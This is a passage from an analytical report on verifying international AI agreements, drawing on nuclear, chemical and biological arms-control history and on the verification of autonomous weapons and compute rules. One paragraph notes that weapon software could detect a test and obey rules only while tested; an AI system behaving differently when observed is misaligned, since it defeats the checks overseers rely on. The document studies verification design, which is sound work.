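Even where more assurance does mean more exposure, the cycle of demands and refusals need not escalate without limit. Suppose each refusal leads to a new demand half as large as the one before. Demands for 10, 5 and 2.5 reports a month, and so on, add up to 20, and the two sides can settle there. If each demand is 20% larger than the last, they never settle. Daley gives a plausible reason for every step of the cycle but does not estimate how strong the cycle is, so talks could spiral, but Daley has not shown that they would.

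Much of the pressure in the cycle comes from domestic opponents, some of whom would not be satisfied by any instrument. Daley assumes from the start that both governments want warning of each other's progress enough to accept some monitoring. A government that wants it that much should be able to overrule some of its hawks, at least when it has good test results to show.

The loop is most convincing when an alarm goes off. A hash that fails to match may mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The verifier will want to see more, and the prover may suspect that the alarm is an excuse to look. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear answer, but does not specify them. A comment under the forum version of the paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, suggests that early systems should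 aim only to produce warnings, not to verify every piece of work. That would take less data, but each warning would leave more to investigate.

### What is still missing

If these designs work, the weights, code and training data never reach the verifier in readable form, so AI companies and their governments lose their best reason to refuse inspection. This political objection therefore depends on a technical question, whether the designs work, which nobody had answered by December 2026. Cankaya's system was still a proposal for critics to find flaws in before anyone built it, and its taps had not been shown to work on a large training cluster.

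The sealed room must also leak almost nothing to the verifier. A prover smuggling data out of its monitored servers needs a fairly fast channel to do anything useful, so Cankaya accepts hidden signals there below a few thousand bits a second. But a leak to the verifier is permanent, so a government would probably want its own security services to spend a long time trying to break the system before admitting it.

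Part of the objection would remain political even if the engineering succeeded. Cankaya's design gives inspectors physical access instead of access to information. Guards or cameras would watch who enters each data center and which machines they touch, and inspectors would take parts away for examination. A commercial operator might accept that, but an intelligence agency would reveal the location of a classified site and the faces of its staff before any hash had been computed. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and the armed forces could then move to secret locations under monitoring. That might protect the location, but a container full of chips still needs a large supply of power, which is hard to hide.

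A less ambitious rule would expose fewer secrets to inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the total computing power a state may own does not require anyone to examine what the chips are doing. The verifier needs only a declaration of the chips and some way to find undeclared clusters. A state that refuses the sealed room might accept a count of its chips, though the cap would limit computing for its hospitals and businesses as well as for forbidden training runs.

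## What arms control history shows about instruments and access

Governments have argued about detection and access before, in talks on nuclear tests, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Open archives and later research now show what the instruments of the time could detect and what some officials said in private. For several of these talks, this evidence is enough to tell whether a ban failed because cheating would have gone undetected, because verification would have exposed too much, or because a necessary party did not want the ban.

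### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the air or under water from far away. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismometers could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. Scientists had data from only one fully contained underground test, an American explosion in 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

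Estimates of what seismology could do swung widely, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. In August 1958, experts from both sides recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts and expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. By January 1959, after more tests in Nevada, the Americans thought the network could do this only for events of about 20 kilotons. An American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions, but the true number turned out to be about zero.

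The Americans wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to determine whether they were nuclear tests. They first asked for about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three in 1960, then withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would accept two or three. An American paper from the talks, *Brief Summary--Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, had earlier rejected any quota "based on a purely political decision", but neither side's 1963 figure came from seismologists.

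A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. In 1962 the Americans expected 10 to 15 unexplained tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. If there were 15, one was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, three inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it and seven would have a 47% chance. If the government needed three secret tests among the 15 tremors, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven. Seismologists cannot determine which of these risks is enough to deter a government.

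In a 1963 memorandum, Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a way for inspections to expose less of the Soviet military without losing much deterrence. He noted that almost three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military sites. The Americans could accept three inspections for the whole country, plus a separate quota of two or three for these areas. That would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five or six.

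In July 1963 the American negotiators in Moscow tried for a complete ban on nuclear tests and gave up within days. The treaty they signed prohibited tests everywhere except underground, so it needed no inspections. Richards and Zavales think a complete ban would have lacked support in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made extensive underground testing a condition of endorsing even the limited treaty.

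By the late 1960s seismologists could tell underground explosions from earthquakes without the monitoring posts or inspections the Americans had wanted in 1963, because explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. No complete test ban followed until 1996. Technical doubt was a real obstacle in 1963, but it cannot explain most of the next three decades, when six countries set off more than 1,500 underground explosions.

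### Decoupling and what counts as adequate

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, added to the doubt by describing a way to cheat called cavity decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush them, and much less energy escapes as waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House thought a factor of ten was more likely.

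Setting off a nuclear device in a large cavity does weaken its seismic signal. When the United States set off a small device in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a packed explosion. But such a cavity is hard to make secretly. In deep salt, a one-kiloton test needs a hole about 50 metres across, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield, so a 10-kiloton test would mean removing about 650,000 cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. The Mississippi cavity was left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion, which a country testing in secret would also have had to hide.

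Opponents of a ban assumed a cheat could overcome these difficulties, while supporters assumed a cheat would probably fail or be caught. Daley uses the dispute to illustrate political scientist Nancy Gallagher's argument that "adequate" is a political standard. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science.

The standard for verification also changed without any change in the instruments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s test of "adequate" verification with a stricter test of "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, who negotiated on missiles for Reagan, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit.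 That is a sensible test, but it still requires someone to decide which violations are significant.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and believe that checking it will not cost too much. Talks failed because the superpowers designed verification as a contest, which encouraged cheating and spying, and because players who did not want serious limits used the difficulties of verification to block them. The study ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified.

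Coe and Vaynman would put more weight on the spying. The test ban's history fits Gallagher's second reason better, because the ban stayed out of reach even after remote seismology had removed much of the need for inspectors.

### Testing the instruments together

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that verification probably did not determine this figure. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Americans raised the figure to 150 overnight because the defence secretary insisted. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits.

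The dispute that followed was over how to measure a bomb's yield. Analysts estimate yield from the size of the tremor, using a formula based on past tests. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the signal. The same bomb causes a larger tremor in Kazakhstan, where the Soviets tested. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site. When American analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they estimated 300 kilotons.

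The American government described Soviet violations as "likely". Van der Vink and Paine concluded that every Soviet test was consistent with the limit, given the best available correction for geology and normal measurement error. Under the treaty, each side was to give the other the yields of two tests from each test site when it ratified, which could have improved the correction. The United States did not ratify, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the two sides did not exchange the data that would have reduced those doubts until June 1988.

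In the summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. They compared seismic readings with a more intrusive method that tracked the shock wave as it crushed a cable in a hole beside the bomb. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) credits joint experiments with changing both governments' views of what the tools could do. In 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with new verification rules.

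The George H. W. Bush administration told the Senate that further limits on nuclear testing would have to wait for an undefined period while the rules were put into practice. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits was unwillingness to stop testing, not the difficulty of verification. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned against testing, but the administration's position supports their conclusion.

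Meanwhile, the international Group of Scientific Experts had been working on the technical side of a complete ban since 1976. It developed and tested ways for countries to share seismic data, and negotiators later built on its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's monitoring system has about 300 stations, which detect waves in the ground, ocean and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. Any member can request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve, so members no longer have to agree on an annual quota.

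These inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted eight that had not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999. *Verifying the CTBT* (Meier, 1999) reports that opponents mainly argued that the United States might need tests to keep its weapons reliable and that other countries could test secretly, and better verification would have answered only the second argument.

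The second objection had some basis. In 2020 the US State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments that released some nuclear energy, as Schneider (2025) notes in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including ones too small for distant sensors to detect. A limit of one kiloton would be much easier to verify, but it would let states keep testing below that limit. Compute thresholds involve a similar tradeoff between how easily a ban can be verified and how much it prohibits.

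### Inspecting factories and laboratories

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could not reliably track these smaller ones, which moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials then realised they could not accept the same inspections, which would give Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and radar.

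The agreement that worked was narrower and let each side permanently monitor one of the other's missile plants. At the Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had also reconsidered its objections and decided that its military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which were embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

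Both sides knew that some cheating could go undetected. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile. American intelligence detected it, but that was not enough to make Russia comply. The two governments never settled the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, applies to thousands of civilian chemical plants. Inspectors can measure stocks and analyse samples for banned chemicals, but they might also learn a company's formulas or see unrelated weapons at a military base. The treaty therefore provides for managed access. During an inspection requested by another member, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that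 what it withheld does not violate the treaty.

Britain had tested these ideas with practice inspections at its own military sites, and the American chemical industry helped to design the rules. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it gave up little by signing. Members can request inspections of suspicious sites, but none did so for at least the first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks but continued to use chemical weapons. Managed access shows that governments will agree to inspections of sensitive sites, but it has not shown how well such inspections work against a hostile government.

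Biological weapons are harder to detect. A factory can grow a vaccine or a weapon in the same equipment, and a small sample can seed a large stock. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put business and defence secrets at risk. Pharmaceutical companies did not want inspectors to learn about their strains of microbes and manufacturing methods. The biodefence programme had secrets too, and in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American researchers had secretly built a model germ factory and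 planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Daley adds that negotiators disagreed about export controls.

The American objections involved both kinds of infeasibility. Visits intrusive enough to catch a small secret programme would have exposed a great deal, and the draft's milder visits might have caught very little. But the United States did not propose another binding inspection system, and later that year it tried to end the negotiations. This suggests it had little interest in a binding system, though it does not show that its technical objections were wrong.

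### Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on cases chosen to differ in period, weapons and states. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because the inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's life. The agency that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so interviewing its staff could help someone plan an assassination. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

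This is good evidence that secrecy can block inspections even in a state with no active weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq had none, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The final months before the war make this doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding active weapons programmes, but the United States invaded anyway.

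Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction. But states could turn civilian aircraft and factories to military use, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain had guaranteed France's border against a German attack in 1925. It refused inspectors partly because it feared France would learn from them that British military stocks were too low to make the guarantee credible.

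Coe and Vaynman argue that intrusive inspection could have worked, because Britain and France thought it had worked in Germany after 1918. But Germany opened a secret fighter pilot school in the Soviet city of Lipetsk in 1925, while Allied inspectors were still in Germany. Inspectors with full access to a country cannot see what it is doing abroad, and the same problem would arise if a country hid a data center on an ally's territory.

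During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing the numbers of nuclear missiles and bombers failed, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit on missiles, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without inspectors. This is their best evidence that a better instrument can make a treaty possible. They find no such change in Iraq, where the access needed for verification remained dangerous to the regime throughout.

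These cases cover about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they involve only a few disputes, and the parties had other reasons for some of their refusals. The cases show that the trade-off is real and sometimes decisive, but not how often it decides the outcome.

### An index of 31 agreements

A broader comparison, *Trust but Quantify*, came out of a two-day research event on arms control and AI in April 2026. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database for intensity of verification on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the six variables they used, the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access had the most weight, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover each had a weight of 1.5. Whether inspectors are independent and whether the treaty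 provides for national technical means counted for less.

| Agreement | What it covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet medium-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
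| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the sea floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute these more to the politics of the negotiations than to how dangerous the weapons were. They think the US-Soviet treaties scored well because each side had the same reasons and ability to demand strong checks from the other.

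The index doesn't measure political conditions, though, so this explanation is an interpretation. The scores also depend on judgment, because Wan and colleagues chose the weights by hand. Their online tool lets users change the weights and watch the rankings move. The Antarctic Treaty's low score shows another weakness, because the treaty gives observers from its main members complete freedom of access to the whole continent at any time.

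The sample is also limited to agreements that exist. It leaves out the complete test ban proposed in 1963 and the 2001 biological weapons protocol, so the index cannot show why they failed. The index measures how much verification states built into treaties, not how often verification prevented a treaty.

### How much was politics

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (September 2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience in nuclear policy, draw a stronger conclusion. They accept that the available technology limited nuclear verification, but they judge that the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad, and they expect the same for AI. The cases above mostly support them, although the political obstacles differed in kind. A better inspection device could have helped with Saddam's fear of assassination and the Soviet fear of spies, but not with the American wish to keep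 testing.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, gives technology much more of the credit. It argues that adversaries agreed to nuclear limits over 60 years largely because engineers built the means to verify them. SALT I and the INF Treaty support this view, but the test ban does not, because the governments went on testing while seismology improved greatly.

Good instruments are also not enough to keep a treaty in force. New START had the second-highest score in the index, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending it, and neither obstacle involved the instruments.

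### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An underground nuclear explosion produces seismic waves that other countries can detect without the tester's cooperation. The test-ban treaty could therefore rely on remote sensors and keep inspections in reserve. A training run has no comparable signature, so verifying a rule on training runs requires cooperation inside data centers from the start.

Nuclear verification also became easier over time, because seismologists kept getting better at detecting explosions and bombs remained harder to hide than files. In AI, by contrast, better algorithms keep reducing the size of the training run that a cheat has to hide. Daley warns that the Group of Scientific Experts took two decades and worked within established arms control institutions, so AI would need much shorter cycles of joint testing.

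Baker thinks states have already accepted some of the disclosures that AI rules would need. Nearly every state has told inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But disclosing those bases added little risk for the superpowers, because satellites could already see many of them and submarines at sea stayed hidden. A state that lists its largest data centers might have no computing capacity that stays hidden in the same way.

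The superpowers could also accept limits partly because each already had enough weapons to destroy the other. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI would not have that reason to hold back. Chemical weapons are a closer match for AI's mix of military and civilian uses, but governments signed the chemical weapons ban when many of them no longer valued the weapons much, and hardly any government sees AI that way.

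Finally, nuclear inspectors had time to learn from their failures. Baker found that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme that nearly succeeded. Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors a chance to uncover and dismantle it, and governments then strengthened the rules. If inspectors missed a forbidden AI training run, the violator could copy the finished model to other servers before anyone improved the inspections.

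## Autonomous weapons, where both obstacles meet

The American sensor at the Soviet missile plant worked because banned and permitted missiles gave off different neutron signatures. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that military AI has no such signal to measure. A ban on autonomous weapons, which find, choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, would therefore be hard to verify even if armies gave inspectors full access. Armies also have strong reasons to allow very little access.

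### One weapon, several modes

The American Patriot air-defence system, which dates from the 1980s, has one mode in which the crew must approve each launch and another in which it fires by itself unless the crew stops it. Both modes use the same radar, launchers and missiles, so an inspector who photographed every part of a battery would not know which mode its crew had used.

The line between permitted and banned weapons is finer for attack drones. An operator can steer a drone by video until it hits, or pick out a truck on the screen and let the software follow it for the last few hundred metres, so that the drone still hits if jamming cuts the radio link. The operator can also give the drone an area to search and a description of what to attack, and let the software choose the target. Most proposed bans are aimed at this last case, but the same airframe, camera and computer can serve for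 all three, and the difference may be a software setting.

If the owner allowed it, inspectors could read a drone's software, but they would learn only what that drone carried on the day they opened it. The owner could install something else after they left, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Reprogramming a drone may take a cable and a few minutes, whereas producing a banned missile takes a factory.

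Reading the software may not settle the question either. In *AI Verification*, an early attempt to design checks for military AI, Mittelsteadt (2021) observed that machine learning often produces code that even talented engineers cannot decipher. Behaviour on the battlefield is ambiguous too. A drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails looks autonomous, but it may be following a target that a person chose earlier, or an operator may be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable.

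A state that switched its drones to autonomous attack could therefore deny it for years. Inspection would have to provide nearly all the deterrence against a violation that takes almost no effort to commit.

A treaty could try to avoid this problem by banning the capability, regardless of how armies use it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. If a treaty banned all such weapons, inspectors would only have to show what a weapon could do. But the ban would probably cover the Patriot and the automatic guns that many navies use against incoming missiles, and few governments would give those up. The draft instead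 forbids autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and attaches conditions to the use of the rest, so inspectors would still have to establish how an army used its weapons.

### What inspectors would learn

More certainty would require access to the weapon's code, its sensor data, the orders its users work under and the network that connects it to its users, all of which would help an enemy. The code and recorded images could show how the software recognises a tank, and so which camouflage would fool it. Rules of engagement tell soldiers when they may fire, so an enemy who knew them could stop just short of what would permit soldiers to fire. Details of the network would show what to jam. Harack and colleagues conclude that an adversary could in theory use nearly any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures.

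Armies have more to lose from a leak than most AI companies do. A company whose model weights leak has a new competitor but can still use its model, while an army whose targeting software leaks may find that its weapons no longer work against the state that has read it. The most useful evidence for verification also comes from combat, when armies are least willing to share anything.

Mittelsteadt's report proposed a way to inspect weapons without exposing all of their software. Experts had tended to assume that inspectors needed to see all of it, since any unseen part might contain an AI program controlling the trigger. Mittelsteadt thought states were unlikely to agree to that and suggested dividing each weapon into zones. Inspectors would treat the secret parts, including the operating system, as closed boxes and assume that AI ran inside them. They would examine only the parts that must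 stay under human control, such as the firing system, and trace where their instructions came from. If an instruction could come from a closed box, the weapon would fail the inspection.

This would let inspectors establish a narrow claim, that nothing on board the drone can fire the weapon without a signal from outside. They could not establish that a person sent the signal, because, as Harack and colleagues note, an automated system at the other end of the link could send it. The restriction would still matter, because such a drone would have to stay in contact with its base and jamming could stop it. But armies want autonomy largely so that weapons can survive jamming, so a government that accepted this check would give up much of the weapon's value and reveal how its firing system works.

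### Why the forecast is poor

Harack and colleagues rate weapons rules as having "very limited" verifiability, rising only to "limited" after the five years of effort that would make data center rules verifiable. Most of what would make data centers verifiable does not apply to weapons. Unlike a data center, which stays in one place and has cables that engineers can attach devices to, a weapon moves, has little computing power to spare for monitoring itself, and may be captured by an enemy.

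The obstacles differ from rule to rule. Verifying limits on a weapon's hardware already looks technically possible, but inspections would reveal too much about the design, and methods for hiding the rest of the weapon are still speculative. Proving that a weapon runs an approved model would require special chips and facilities that nobody is known to have built. Harack and colleagues optimistically estimate that several years of focused work might produce them. Rules on how soldiers use a weapon are the hardest to verify, because somebody would have to translate the law of war into tests that a computer could run on the weapon's records.

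The low rating therefore reflects both technical and political obstacles, and solving one would not remove the other. Harack and colleagues expect weapons rules to stay politically difficult even with better technology. Their rating is biased towards pessimism, because they chose weapons as the most secretive case and gave little weight to inspectors and other methods that depend on people. Adding these methods might raise the chance of catching a violation, but would also expose more sensitive information.

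### What weaker checks could prove

Negotiators could settle for a rule that is easier to check, such as a limit on features that inspectors can see or measure. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour on a battery lasting 25 minutes cannot travel more than 25 kilometres, whatever its software does. A 1996 agreement on landmines took this approach by requiring anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. The UN draft proposes limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area, against which types of target and for how many attacks, but it makes these limits duties of the user.

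Target type is harder to see than range. A missile that homes in on radar signals cannot easily attack a person on foot, because its sensor does not register one. A drone with a camera can attack whatever its software recognises, and the software can change. Harack and colleagues suggest a different hardware limit, in which the state shows that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. This limit has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because better software will eventually make full autonomy possible on a weaker chip. An owner could also swap the battery or the computer after an inspection. A limit on range would also apply to drones that a person controls throughout, so armies would lose permitted weapons along with forbidden ones.

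The parties could also watch agreed tests in which a drone must wait for authorisation, stay inside a set perimeter and switch itself off on command. If it did so in all 300 trials, the observers could be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below 1%. The result would apply only to the tested software. To check that weapons in service run the same software, inspectors would need a fingerprint of it, such as the cryptographic hash Mittelsteadt proposes. Each update would change the fingerprint and require new tests. Software could also detect a test and follow the rules only while the test lasts, which Help Net Security compares to malware that stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

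Neither option shows what happened in a particular attack. For that, the state could keep records that it cannot later alter undetected, as the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed for autonomous weapons in 2013. A control station would store the video the operator saw, the order to attack and the time, and commit to the file by releasing only its hash. After a complaint or an agreed delay, the state would give the originals to a neutral examiner. Harack and colleagues add that stations could send the hashes in daily or weekly batches, so that nobody could use them to count the drones in the air.

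Such a record could prove that the file has not changed since the day of the attack. It could also show how quickly an operator worked. An operator who approved 120 targets in an hour had an average of 30 seconds for each, which suggests the human decision was a formality. The record would not show that a person rather than a script gave the approval, or that the state logged every attack. Storage is also a problem, since half an hour of compressed video can take up a gigabyte. A drone that destroys itself on impact has to transmit the video beforehand, and if jamming blocks the transmission, the record stops at the point where the drone may have begun acting alone.

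An examiner would also learn about operations, personnel and equipment. Harack and colleagues consider delaying disclosure by several years. Delayed disclosure would be less dangerous and might still deter some abuses, but the other side would have to wait years to learn whether it had been cheated.

Reviewing an incident afterwards needs less cooperation, because the victim often has the wreckage. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets by itself. The agency identified the commercial Nvidia computer on board. Harack and colleagues would like weapons to carry hardware that lets investigators recover a fingerprint of the model from the wreckage without revealing the model itself. If 5% of the drones of some type carried unapproved software, fingerprints from 60 randomly chosen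 wrecks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But no such hardware is known to exist, and the wrecks that armies recover are not a random sample. A fingerprint would also not show which of the approved software's settings the weapon had used.

### What states said in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and their expert group first met in 2017. The group's December 2025 draft does not provide for international verification. States would conduct legal reviews of new weapons and investigate incidents themselves. They could voluntarily share their review practices, taking account of national security and commercial secrets.

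The most common objection to a binding treaty was that it was unnecessary. In a paper for the expert group, the Russian Federation (2021) opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. The Russian Federation (2024) told the convention's members that existing law applied fully and did not need adapting. A March 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint listed the United States and Russia among the countries that considered existing law sufficient. Türkiye's delegate said at the expert group's September 2026 session that the text's references to human control created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

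In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia listed limits on targets, duration and area as ways to exercise human control, much as the expert group's draft does, but it wanted each state to choose among them. The disagreement was therefore not mainly over what human control involves. Russia's definition of autonomous weapons covered only fully autonomous machines "other than ordnance", which might exclude a drone that is itself the bomb.

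The same submission contains the nearest thing to an objection that checks would be too intrusive. Russia said that states had no duty to publish their legal reviews or share information about them with anyone, and that any exchange should respect national security and trade secrets. The draft's allowance for secrecy is similar. Both concern paperwork, and neither responds to a proposal to inspect weapons.

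None of these governments argued that violations would escape detection; that argument came from outside the talks. In 2021, Mittelsteadt blamed the slow progress of AI arms control partly on a lack of practical ways to verify it, and Help Net Security maintains that verification has to work before any agreement can rely on it.

The governments' silence may mean little, since the draft had no inspection clause to oppose. A government that expects its rivals to cheat may also find it easier to say that existing law is enough. But the law of war has no permanent inspection body either, so a state content to rely on it for autonomous weapons is not, at least openly, making inspection a condition of accepting rules.

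By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Sixty-six of them were members of the convention. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording of the mandate through the week.

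| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
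| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" and had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the talks were extended for two years with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while admitting that others might view it less favorably. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block any binding text in 2028 as well.

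The disputed words concerned whether there would be binding rules at all, so this was a "not needed" objection, or perhaps governments were unwilling to accept rules and found it convenient to phrase it that way. One motive, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, is that leading developers of AI weapons such as Russia and the United States want more freedom to build them. The convention's history also suggests that verification was not the decisive obstacle. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness even though they had no inspection system, but armies wanted those lasers much less than they now want autonomous drones.

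### A promise about nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). They set up no means of checking this statement, which Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

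It is hard to imagine a check that states would have accepted. The procedure for ordering a nuclear launch is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector who understood it would know how to disrupt it. Even basic facts about such procedures can stay in doubt for decades. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and outside experts still disagree about how much of it was automatic.

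The two governments could do without verification because they gave up so little by making the promise. The United States had already made the commitment on its own, so a joint version would have required no concession, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* pointed out before the meeting. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes Sullivan as saying that neither country had seemed about to hand the decision to AI. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the promise, since a machine that could launch by itself would take the decision away from them. A ban on autonomous drones has no such safeguard, because an army that breaks it gains an advantage.

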